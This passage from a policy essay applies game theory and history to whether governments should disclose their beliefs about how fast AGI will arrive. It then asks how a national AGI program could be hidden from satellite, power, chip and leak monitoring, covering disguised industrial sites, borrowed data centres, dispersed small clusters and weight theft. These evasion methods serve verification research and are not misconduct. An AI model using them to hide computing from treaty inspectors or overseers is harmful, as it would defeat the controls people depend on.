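The most obvious reason for a state to reveal its takeoff beliefs is to get funding. An administration that expects a fast takeoff needs Congress to pay for its plans, and Congress knows that administrations tend to ask for too much. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when exaggeration carries no direct penalty, a speaker in this position ends up reporting only a rough category, because listeners would have reason to discount anything more exact.

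A simple version of their model shows how rough the administration's message has to be. Suppose its estimate of the chance of fast takeoff could be anything from 0 to 100%, and Congress considers every value equally likely. Congress wants to spend in proportion to the true estimate, but the administration always wants it to act as if the figure were 10 points higher. The administration can then credibly tell Congress only whether the chance is above or below 30%. Congress treats "below" as 15% and "above" as 65%. An administration at exactly 30% would like Congress to act on 40%, which is equally far from both, so either answer serves it equally well. If the two disagreed by only 2 points, the administration could credibly report which of five ranges its estimate fell in. If they disagreed by 25 points or more, Congress would learn nothing.

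President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, is a very imprecise message. It puts the stakes in the top category but gives no probability or date.

Allies may believe more of what a state says, because their interests are closer to its own. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that talk can reveal everything when speaker and listener want the same thing, but nothing useful when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Washington needs allied governments to give up chip sales to China, and they are more likely to agree if they know what Washington fears. But an ally that learns Washington expects to dominate every other military may start to worry about its own independence.

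A government might also speak openly to deter a rival. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union secretly builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) uses the film to illustrate that a secret weapon can't discourage an attack. Similarly, a government that would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence can deter the bid only if the rival knows it would.

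However, saying so may not be enough. In Fearon's model, one state decides how much to grab and the other decides whether to fight over it. If the second state can announce any intention without penalty, it will always make whichever announcement leads to the smallest grab, so the first state learns nothing from it. Fearon lists ways to back an announcement with sacrifice or risk, such as building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, or promising something to voters who will punish a retreat. A government that did these things over AGI would be more convincing, but it would also alarm an indifferent rival much more than a speech would.

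Finally, a state may speak to open talks about a shared danger. In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division can satisfy both. If they shared what they knew and concluded that the odds were even, each would expect only $30 from fighting, and many divisions would be better for both. Washington and Beijing could likewise both refuse a joint slowdown because each privately expects to win the race. Exchanging evidence might show at least one of them that it is wrong.

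Warnings about losing control of AI are more likely to be credible than most statements between rivals, because neither country wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized people from using a nuclear weapon. They argue that sharing safety research would also signal cooperative intentions. Chinese scientists could check the results themselves by repeating the experiments.

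Candor about takeoff does not remove every cause of conflict. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, puts more weight on commitment problems than on hidden information. Even if two governments agreed completely about takeoff, the weaker one could not hold the stronger to its promises after the balance of power changed. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, separates attempts to show a rival that the two sides' goals are compatible from attempts to extract concessions. A government that tells Beijing about the danger while telling voters that it must dominate is attempting both, and each makes the other harder.

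### A rule for speaking or keeping quiet

The main cost of speaking is that an indifferent rival may mobilize, meaning that it starts a crash program of its own. Let *G* be what the government gains by speaking and *H* the harm it would suffer if the rival mobilized. The speech raises the chance that the rival will mobilize from *p* to *q*. As an illustration, the government should speak if

*G* > (*q* − *p*) × *H*

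Suppose the gain from the speech is 3 and the harm from mobilization is 10. If the speech raises the chance of mobilization from 10% to 50%, it adds expected harm of 0.4 × 10, or 4, and the government should keep quiet. If the chance is already 40% without the speech, the added harm is only 1, and the government should speak. The government breaks even when the chance without the speech is 20%.

Silence therefore becomes less useful as AI capabilities become public. A rival that has watched AI agents do research already knows much of what it would learn from a speech about takeoff. It becomes more likely to mobilize whether or not anyone gives the speech, so the speech makes less difference. By November 2026, Chinese laboratories were openly discussing recursive self-improvement, and the Communist Party's theory journal had published a warning about an intelligence explosion. American silence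 about takeoff would have offered more protection in 2024, when the US-China commission published its recommendation, than it could now.

A speech can also lower the chance of mobilization. If a warning about losing control persuaded some Chinese leaders that nobody could safely win, and this cut the chance from 40% to 30%, the speech would be worthwhile even if it achieved nothing else. But evidence that a system is dangerous is usually also evidence that it is powerful, so the government could not be sure which conclusion Chinese leaders would draw.

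The numbers are invented, and no intelligence agency could supply real ones with any confidence, so the rule is more useful for showing what to compare than for calculating an answer. The decision depends on how much the speech itself would change the rival's behavior. High stakes, which advocates of a public crash program often cite, don't settle it because they raise both *G* and *H*.

### Can silence keep a secret?

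Staying quiet conceals a state's beliefs only if its rival doesn't draw conclusions from the silence. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) models a salesman who knows the quality of a product and may withhold facts about it but can't lie. The seller of the best product gains by proving its quality. Buyers then know that anyone who stays quiet has something worse, so the seller of the second-best product discloses too, and the same reasoning applies to each seller below. Buyers end up assuming the worst about anyone who withholds information, and every seller discloses everything.

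*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this kind of model to 1981 work by Milgrom and Sanford Grossman, and contrasts it with cheap talk. Takeoff beliefs fall between the two, because an administration can publish test results that others can check, but it can't prove that it doesn't expect an intelligence explosion.

The worst news for Beijing would be that Washington expects a fast takeoff and means to use it. If Washington doubted that a fast takeoff was coming, it could reassure Beijing by saying so, so its silence might look sinister. Silence is more suspicious the more likely a doubtful government would be to speak. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington expects a fast takeoff, and that it would keep quiet if it did. If a doubtful government would also keep quiet, the estimate stays at 20%. Silence raises it to 33% if a doubtful government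 would express its doubts half the time, and to 71% if it would do so 90% of the time.

Milgrom's result requires communication to be costless and buyers to know when the salesman is withholding information. Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides on company reporting, explains that when disclosure is costly, or the manager may have nothing to disclose, investors can't assume that silence means the worst possible news. Both exceptions apply to what governments say about AGI. Many governments probably have no settled view of takeoff, and admitting doubt can upset investors, voters or allies.

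A third exception comes from the finance professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng, who summarize their work in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest*. They argue that a speaker who dislikes risk and doesn't know what the audience wants to hear is most likely to keep quiet when the information is extreme in either direction, because extreme news divides audiences the most. They cite studies finding that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and middling ones the most likely. If governments behave the same way, a silent administration could think AGI is nonsense or expect it next year, and Beijing would have trouble telling which.

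Silence about a subject reveals more when it comes from a body that used to discuss it. The US-China commission may have turned to other problems after 2024, but a suspicious analyst in Beijing could easily read its later silence about an AGI program, together with its classified recommendation, as a sign that the program had become secret. A government that wants its silence to reveal nothing would have to keep quiet from before it had anything to hide.

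### Feigned doubt

A government could say that it thinks AGI is far off instead of keeping quiet. The best-known theory of this behavior starts from the Korean War. In the fall of 1950, American leaders had to decide whether to advance through North Korea toward the Chinese border. China had threatened to intervene, but the Americans saw few troops south of the Yalu River, no preparations for air raids on Beijing and no economic mobilization. Even in late November, the American command estimated that about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops. But more than 300,000 Chinese soldiers had crossed into Korea in secret, hiding by day. They defeated the UN offensive that General Douglas MacArthur had promised would bring the troops "home by Christmas".

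It is puzzling that China didn't try to stop the advance by showing its strength. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, argues that a strong state has conflicting incentives in a crisis. If it reveals its strength, its opponent will concede more, but will also be better prepared if war comes anyway. A strong state may therefore sometimes demand only as much as a weak one would, accepting a worse deal to keep the advantage of surprise.

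In Slantchev's model, the opponent arms only if it thinks the state is likely enough to be strong. For example, suppose arming is so expensive that the opponent will do it only if it expects to raise its chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Arming would raise that chance by 5 points against a weak state and by 30 points against a strong one, whose own chance of winning would fall from 80% to 50%. The opponent should then arm if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that the state is strong. A strong state that can keep this estimate below 20% keeps its 80% chance of winning.

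AGI fits Slantchev's model fairly closely if a crash program takes the place of arming. The AGI case may favor deception even more than the model does, because an indifferent rival isn't bargaining over AGI, so a government loses no concessions by feigning doubt, though it does lose the chance to discuss the danger.

Slantchev also concludes that the absence of a costly signal doesn't prove weakness. People who doubt that Beijing is racing rely on such absences when they point to the things it hasn't done, much as American officials did in 1950. But some of their evidence is hard to explain as concealment. China's soldiers lost no strength by marching at night, whereas a government secretly racing to AGI would have weakened its own program by delaying purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips.

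The same test applies to Washington. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, but a government feigning doubt would have said the same. The administration was also loosening chip controls, which a government that secretly expected a fast takeoff would have been unlikely to do, so Krishnan was probably sincere.

Unlike silence, feigned doubt can also be exposed as a lie. Suppose silence leaves the rival with a 10% chance of mobilizing. A denial lowers the chance to 5% if the rival believes it, but raises it to 70% if a leak shows that the government was lying. The denial is then better than silence only if the chance of exposure is below about 8%. Keeping the chance that low would be hard, because the government's real belief would have to guide budgets, chip policy and military planning across several agencies.

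A denial would also mislead people the government needs. Allies would see less reason to restrict chip sales, and civil servants might believe the official line and put off preparing. Green and Long describe a milder version of this in American war games, where few participants are cleared to know about the most secret weapons. The others are told to trust that the weapons will work, which one game designer called "magic pixie dust". Rendall and colleagues warn that governments that dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may grow complacent about losing control of it. A government that persuaded other countries to take that view would also encourage it among its own people.

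### When knowing is enough to respond

States have faced similar choices about secret weapons. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) studied long peacetime rivalries and found that a state is more likely to reveal a secret military capability when the capability could be duplicated and when the adversary might struggle to counter it.

Their 2017 article has examples of both choices. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Americans needed years to recover some of what they had lost. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air defense communications. This was less risky because the Americans had other ways to gather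 intelligence and the Soviet air defense bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

If a state reveals that it believes in a fast takeoff, a rival can respond, most obviously by starting a crash program. Chinese companies are probably only months behind American ones, so China could respond quickly, which gives Washington a reason to conceal such a belief. But China is short of advanced chips, and the longer the shortage lasts, the less Washington risks by revealing the belief. An American official who thinks export controls are working therefore has less reason to be secretive than one who thinks they have failed.

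States can sometimes reveal what a weapon does without revealing how. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that the technology was real but fed them misleading details. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence that the Soviets had developed a countermeasure. In a review of Green and Long's work, Holmes (2020, *Article Review 145*) argues more generally that a state can do both, gaining political benefits by showing a capability while withholding the technical data.

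This is harder with AI, because knowing that a method works may be the most valuable part of the secret. OpenAI didn't explain how o1 worked, but DeepSeek soon matched it anyway. A government that announced an intelligence explosion while hiding the algorithms would still be showing its rivals what kind of research to pursue.

Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure*, which sets out a framework for long-term military competition, says a state can conceal a system to delay its rival's response or disclose information so that the rival wastes resources on defenses. An American government that privately expected a slow takeoff might therefore talk up AGI to get China to waste money on it. But unlike air defenses built against a bomber that doesn't exist, the chips and engineers in a Chinese AGI program would remain useful even if takeoff never came. If takeoff turned out to be fast, the American government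 would have created the competitor it most feared.

### Leaders, laggards and the speed of takeoff

A country that is ahead in AI has a stronger reason than one that is behind to keep an indifferent rival from taking an interest, because its lead is safe only while the rival isn't trying to close it. If the rival starts racing anyway, the leader gains little by hiding its takeoff beliefs, and it can be open about them to seek money, allies and negotiations.

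A country that is behind and expects a fast takeoff has reason to seem uninterested if the leader doesn't expect one, so that the leader goes on selling it chips and publishing research until it catches up. Once the leader is racing, the laggard's best hope may be to persuade it to slow down by warning of the danger. The leader will discount these warnings, since a country that is losing a race would call for a pause whether or not it believed in the danger. Chinese appeals for global AI governance face this suspicion in Washington. China's warnings would be harder to dismiss if they were backed by experiments that American scientists could repeat.

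A rival's existing beliefs matter for the same reason as in the decision rule. Suppose leaders who regard AGI as a fantasy would have a 1% chance of mobilizing without a speech and a 5% chance after one. If their mobilizing would do the speaker a harm of 10, the speech adds only 0.4 to the expected harm. For leaders who are already mobilizing and would go from 90% to 95%, it adds 0.5. A gain of 3 from speaking far exceeds either figure. Secrecy is the better choice when the rival is wavering, but a wavering government can look much like a dismissive one from outside.

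The true speed of takeoff may differ from what the government expects. If takeoff is slow, the rival will have years to notice it and respond, so silence gains little. A speech could still start a wasteful contest, but neither country would be likely to dominate the other. If takeoff is fast, a year of silence could decide the contest, because a rival that waits for visible proof will have only months to react.

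Staying silent could also help a leading state avoid an early race but leave it facing a crisis late in the takeoff. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could develop superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its nuclear-armed adversaries had not grasped what superintelligence meant, could not tell how close the state was, or believed they might still win. Silence helps with the first condition. But none of the three would hold if a rival recognized the stakes in the last months of a fast takeoff, when it could see the leader's progress and had no hope of catching up.

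| Speaker | Rival | Takeoff | Likely best course | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Thinks AGI is a fantasy | Fast | Speak if money at home depends on it | The rival may be closer to changing its mind than it looks |
| Leader | Wavering | Fast | Keep quiet about the prize; share safety evidence privately | The rival wakes late and attacks |
| Leader | Already racing | Fast | Speak openly and seek talks | Each side expects to win and refuses a deal |
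| Leader | Any | Slow | Speak; there is little to hide | Both countries waste money |
| Laggard | Leader is wavering | Fast | Keep quiet while catching up | Exposure brings tighter chip controls |
| Laggard | Leader is racing | Fast | Warn of the danger with evidence the leader can check | The leader sees a delaying tactic |
| Laggard | Any | Slow | Speak freely and follow cheaply | Missing the signs if takeoff speeds up |

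These recommendations concern the speaker's own advantage. A strategy that helps one government win the race may still be bad for its citizens if the race could end with nobody in control of a superintelligence.

### One speech, two audiences

An American president can't easily follow the advice in the table to keep quiet about the prize in front of Beijing while using it to persuade Congress, because a public speech reaches both. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) analyzed this problem in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* for speakers such as a company whose statements about its profits reach both its bondholders and its union. They found that a second audience can help or hurt the speaker's credibility with the first.

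Suppose an administration that expects a fast takeoff would gain 4 if Congress believed this and lose 3 if Beijing did. An administration that expects a slow takeoff could gain 1 by exaggerating to Congress, but would lose 2 if the exaggeration frightened Beijing. Neither audience can trust what it is told in private, because both types of administration would tell Congress that takeoff will be fast and Beijing that it will be slow. But both audiences hear a public statement, so each type does better by being honest. The administration that expects a fast takeoff gains a net 1 by saying so, and the other would lose a net 1 by exaggerating. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

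This result is uncomfortable for critics of race rhetoric. If American officials know that public race talk could provoke China and engage in it anyway, Congress and Beijing have more reason to think they mean it. But most officials probably don't weigh the risk of alarming Beijing, and a risk they ignore doesn't make them more credible.

If Beijing's reaction mattered more, so that alerting China lowered the administration's payoff by 6 instead of 3, even an administration that expected a fast takeoff would deny it in public, and nobody could learn its beliefs from its speeches. Farrell and Gibbons call it subversion when a speaker could be honest with one audience in private but can't be when the other is listening.

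Sometimes the speaker does best by remaining "inscrutable", as they put it. Their example is a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If the boss names the winner, the other candidate leaves, but if the boss says nothing, both may stay in the hope of getting it. A government could be in the same position. Suppose Congress would fund a large AI program if it thought fast takeoff had a 5% chance, Beijing would mobilize at 20%, and both currently put the chance at 10%. As long as the government says nothing to change their minds, it gets the money and Beijing doesn't mobilize.

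The US government has done something similar, perhaps unintentionally. It has promoted the Genesis Mission as a way to speed up science, and in its AI Action Plan it justified data centers and power lines by citing jobs and exports. If such arguments can secure 2 of the 3 units of gain in the decision rule, a public declaration about takeoff adds only 1. With a harm of 10, the government should keep quiet about takeoff if speaking would raise the chance of Chinese mobilization by more than 10 percentage points.

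Classified briefings offer another way to separate the audiences. *Lobbying with two audiences* extends Farrell and Gibbons's model to claims that the speaker can prove, and finds that full disclosure may then be possible in private but not in public. An example would be an administration showing a few congressional committees the test results of an unreleased model. But the study also finds that when full disclosure is possible only in private, the speaker is always better off in public, where it can withhold information. Congress would therefore have to demand closed sessions, since an administration probably wouldn't volunteer for them.

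### What a democracy owes its citizens

The analysis so far treats citizens as one more audience to manage, which many people would object to. If a government expected AI to upend the economy and the balance of power within a few years, its citizens would have a strong claim to know. They would pay for its plans and bear the risk if those plans went wrong. They also couldn't vote sensibly on a policy without knowing the reason for it.

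Katzke and Futerman take the objection further, arguing that a program that moved quickly, in secret and without public input would answer to almost nobody, and that the few people who controlled the result would have enormous power over everyone else in the country. A government that hid its beliefs to protect such a program would weaken its best argument for an American victory, the usual one that a democracy would use superintelligence better than a dictatorship.

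A democracy that conceals its takeoff beliefs hides the reason for its policy from voters, and briefing a few committees wouldn't fully make up for that. Defenders of secrecy can reply that democracies have always kept military secrets, and that voters accept this as long as elected representatives oversee the secrets. That is a fair defense of hiding weapon designs and intelligence sources, but voters can still know the reason for a policy when those are hidden. Americans in 1943, for example, didn't know about the atomic bomb, but they knew that their country was at war and why.

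Democracies may be bad at this sort of concealment. Slantchev points out that open debate makes it hard for a democratic leader to feign weakness, and argues that this can be a disadvantage in a crisis. An autocrat can hide both strength and doubt. But openness helps an American government that isn't planning a crash AGI program, because its public budget and open legislative disputes make that easier for Beijing to believe.

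A government could also publish what AI systems can do, how experts disagree about takeoff and what might go wrong, without promising to reach AGI first. This would give voters most of the information they need, and some Chinese readers might find it less threatening than a call for a Manhattan Project. But a sober official estimate that takeoff could be fast might do more than a slogan to persuade an undecided rival to race.

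How much that risk should count depends on whether honesty toward citizens is one benefit among others or a limit on what a government may do. If it is a benefit, it belongs in *G*, and a large enough danger from China could outweigh it. If it is a limit, a democratic government may keep quiet for a while about particular evidence, but it may not tell citizens that it doubts something it believes. The second view seems closer to what most democracies profess. A government that accepts it gives up less than it might seem, because feigned doubt was already the riskiest option. It works only if almost nobody finds out.

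## Could a national AGI crash program be kept secret?

A government probably couldn't hide a full-scale AGI program for more than a year or two. It could more easily hide the program's purpose, and more easily still its progress. It would also want to protect its methods and its model weights, the numbers that would let anyone with enough chips run the finished model. A state can keep one of these secrets and lose another. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the American public until August 1945, while Soviet spies were sending its designs to Moscow.

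Katzke and Futerman think the United States could hardly mislead China about how close it was to superintelligence, because China could monitor energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers' activity. Most of those signs would show that a program existed but reveal much less about its purpose or progress.

### Power, heat and cleared land

The largest known AI data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. In late November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that the site's computers could draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), compared with the roughly 800 MW that San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW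 in 2028.

Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse in satellite images: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and a substation. Analysts can also use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch's analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Most of their estimates are rougher, and about four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

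Analysts can follow a Chinese site in the same way. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a data center in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. The analysts judged that one building was running by June 2025, partly because satellite images showed the colored streaks that spinning fans leave. By August 2026 they put the site at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. But this was an easy case, because Huawei wasn't hiding the site and had begun work there with an official ceremony.

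The army chose Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford for the Manhattan Project partly because they were isolated, then secured them with barbed wire, checkpoints and round-the-clock guards, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes. At its peak in 1944 the project employed roughly 130,000 people, most of whom built or ran its factories. Isolation would be less useful now, because satellites can easily spot a huge fenced building in the desert with its own power line.

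An AI data center needs fewer people than the Manhattan Project did, but still many. About 3,000 worked on OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that such workers come from several organizations and vetting them all is hard. It calls the Manhattan Project comparison "somewhat inapt" because an AI project on this scale would be much harder to hide.

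Chips can also be traced. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory in leading AI chips. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. The DX rating that the US-China commission wanted would make chips easier to trace, because every supplier would see the rating on the orders.

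An all-out program would be too big to hide. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a national project could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's efficiency, they would draw about 23,000 MW, compared with 15,700 MW for all 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks.

### Borrowed buildings

A government could also take over part of the existing commercial data centers instead of building anything. The buildings are visible, but few people know who is using the chips inside. AI companies rent much of their computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, under arrangements they often keep secret. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database of sites covered about 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

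Paying customers would notice if the government took chips away from them. But if it took only new capacity as buildings opened, nobody would lose a service they already had. The main risk of exposure would then come from data center staff, who would know that one tenant had taken several halls and wouldn't let them in.

The program would also need a cover story that fit its size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study of how inspectors might catch cheating, gives the example of an AI company that claims to be using $1 billion worth of computing power for weather simulations. The Genesis Mission, with its government supercomputers and company partners, would be a more believable cover. Nothing suggests that it is one, but a Chinese analyst couldn't rule that out from photographs.

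A secret project could also use a disused steel mill or aluminum smelter, which already has a large power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that electricity records alone would expose even a fairly large AI site. A steady load of 10 MW looks much like that of a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. Cooling equipment on the roof of a mill would be harder to explain. Some Amazon data centers hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious outdoor fans, but Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power.

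A state could even put the chips under the sea. A Chinese company, Highlander, already runs small commercial data centers on the seabed off Hainan. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked whether someone could train a leading model this way on 100,000 H100s. They found that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would be the problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and technicians can't easily reach a sealed capsule on the seabed.

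The construction would also be hard to hide. Only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables, and commercial ships carry transponders that anyone can track. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state seeking secrecy would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised industrial building.

### How much computing power could a state hide?

The best estimates come from people who study how to verify a future AI treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that a state could probably hide individual clusters of 5,000 AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reveal most undisguised sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They also estimate that outsiders can't trace the owners of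 on the order of a million AI chips worldwide, which puts a rough ceiling on the size of any hidden cluster.

| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | Approximate power use | Could a state hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 MW | Probably |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Only with a disguise |
| 100,000 | 100 to 200 MW | Difficult, but outsiders can't rule it out |
| 1 million | 850 MW | Very unlikely at one site |
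| 27 million | 23,000 MW | No |

The 10,000 threshold is based on little evidence, mostly the results of an automated classifier that found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies have better satellites than the researchers who built the classifier, but they would lack some tools that treaty inspectors might have, such as access to a rival's electricity records.

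A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would have about a fifteenth of Colossus 2's computing power, or roughly as much as xAI used to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Epoch AI has found that the computing power of the largest single site doubles every seven months. At that rate, after another year the largest public site would have about fifty times as much as the hidden one. Better algorithms would help the hidden program do more with the same chips, but they would help everyone else too.

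So a state could secretly run a program that stayed some way behind the leaders, but it would struggle to overtake them in secret unless it found a far more efficient method. People who expect a fast takeoff will take that exception seriously, because AI systems doing research on even 100,000 chips might discover such a method.

Splitting the work among twenty clusters of 5,000 chips would make each one easier to hide. But if each had a 5% chance of being discovered in a year, the chance that all twenty would go unnoticed that year would be only about 36%. Still, finding one would not necessarily reveal the others, and developers are getting better at training a model across many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblowers and records of who has handled each chip could still expose such a network.

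### What Georgy Flyorov noticed

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign science journals. Flyorov, who had helped discover a new kind of uranium fission two years earlier, concluded that Western scientists were doing classified work on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build its own, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The army recalled him from the front in 1943.

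Flyorov was right, but Soviet intelligence already knew about the British and American efforts. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* dates the first intelligence reports to shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. His letter may have mattered less than the spies, but it shows that a specialist can work out a program's purpose just from what people have stopped publishing.

A sudden stop in publishing would be a less useful clue about American AI companies, which already publish little about their best methods. It would be more obvious at Chinese companies, which release their models with detailed papers. A careful government would have them keep publishing minor results to hide the change.

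The absence of researchers would be harder to hide. AI researchers speak at conferences, post online and announce new jobs, so a rival could notice within weeks if dozens of prominent ones went quiet after moving to a secure site, as Aschenbrenner imagined. The US-China commission's plan would avoid this problem because it relies on contracts with existing companies, so researchers could sign new secrecy agreements and keep working where they are.

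*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists ways to detect a covert project. Investigators could check financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals, talk to researchers and those close to them, or pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who accepts. The paper is about enforcing an agreement, but a foreign spy service could use similar methods.

Some insiders might need little persuading to reveal a secret AGI program. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that people working on a secret AI project may themselves be afraid of what they are building. Many physicists at Los Alamos had moral doubts too, but until 1945 they also feared Nazi Germany. An AI researcher who learned that the rival country wasn't racing would have much less reason to keep quiet.

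### The odds over two years

Suppose a rival is watching for construction, power use, chip orders, missing researchers and leaks. If each of these five signs independently has a 30% chance per year of exposing the program, the chance that it stays secret for two years is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 35%.

How long a program has to stay hidden matters just as much. With the same 30% yearly chances, it would have a 41% chance of staying hidden for six months. Building new data centers can take two years before training starts, which is another reason to borrow existing ones.

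The five signs are unlikely to be independent. A program inside a commercial data center would hide its construction, power use and chip orders in the same way, so if the cover worked for one, it would probably work for the others. Suppose the cover is equally likely to be good or bad, and each sign has a 5% chance per year of exposing the program if the cover is good and a 55% chance if it is bad. Each sign's average chance is still 30% per year, but the chance of keeping the program secret for two years is now also about 30%, ten times as high as before, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the cover is good.

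A rival may also want more than one sign before it believes that a program exists. If it needs two of the five, the chance of secrecy in the original example rises from 3% to 18%, and at 10% each it rises from 35% to 76%. In practice, one sign would prompt analysts to search for others, which would lower these figures. The percentages are invented to illustrate why a long list of possible clues doesn't make discovery certain.

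### The spies at Los Alamos

Counterintelligence agents on the Manhattan Project handled more than 1,500 cases in which someone had passed classified information to an unauthorized person, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks were harmless. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF* recounts that one contractor left a classified file at a New York train station. But the agents never suspected the people who did the most damage.

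At least four people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. According to *Spies*, a history of the laboratory's wartime espionage, Fuchs gave a Soviet courier sketches of Fat Man, the plutonium bomb. The public learned about Seborer only in 2019, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Manhattan Project's own historians also didn't realize how much was leaking. In 1944 they wrote that prompt action had kept spies from passing on any substantial amount of information, according to a newly declassified page quoted in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014).

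The Soviet Union still needed years to build reactors and make plutonium before it tested its first bomb in 1949. A thief who stole a model's weights could start using it almost at once, given enough suitable chips. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that the files may run to terabytes, but that someone with unrestricted access could easily copy them. A portable drive can hold a file of that size.

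Limiting the speed of outgoing connections would make large files harder to steal. Copying two terabytes takes less than five hours at one gigabit per second, but about six months at one megabit per second. AI Frontiers also proposes purpose-built, fortress-like data centers. Neither measure would do much to protect a new training method, which a researcher could memorize.

In 2024 a RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues, *Securing AI Model Weights*, set out five levels of protection, the highest meant to guard against the most capable states. Katzke and Futerman cite it in warning that such states may be able to steal the weights despite strict security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judged that foreign powers had probably already penetrated the existing labs. It also warned that a national project built from ordinary commercial components could contain hidden Chinese devices,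 and that moving the supply chain to the United States would take years.

AI has since become better at hacking. A rival with a system like Anthropic's Mythos could use it to look for flaws in a lab's defenses. The lab could use a similar system to find and fix the flaws first, but it would have to fix all of them, because the rival needs only one to get in.

Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma. If China can spy on an American project, it may be able to keep up by copying, and if it can't, it may feel that it has to stop the project by force. But China might also learn that a project was close to success without being able to steal it, which could be the most dangerous combination.

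### Progress that outsiders can't see

In November 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than any they had released. Both companies were openly trying to build AGI, and satellite images showed the data centers they used, but the images couldn't show how good the latest models were. A government program could hide its progress in the same way, even after its existence became public.

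People at the companies told Axios about the models, so they weren't completely secret. But a rival who hears that a model is far more powerful still doesn't know whether it can do a month or a year of research on its own. Knowing what chips a program has and how long they have been running would give a rough upper limit on the computing power that went into a model, but it wouldn't reveal whether the program had found a better algorithm.

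States can also miss progress that nobody is hiding. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* concludes from DeepSeek's sudden fame in January 2025 that the United States and its allies had no reliable system for tracking AI progress in China. DeepSeek had been releasing strong models that anyone could download since 2024. The paper also treats DeepSeek's rise as confirmation that the Chinese government was racing to AGI, a much larger claim. An intelligence service surprised by a company it hadn't been watching may wrongly infer that a secret program exists.

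### Where would it be easier, the United States or China?

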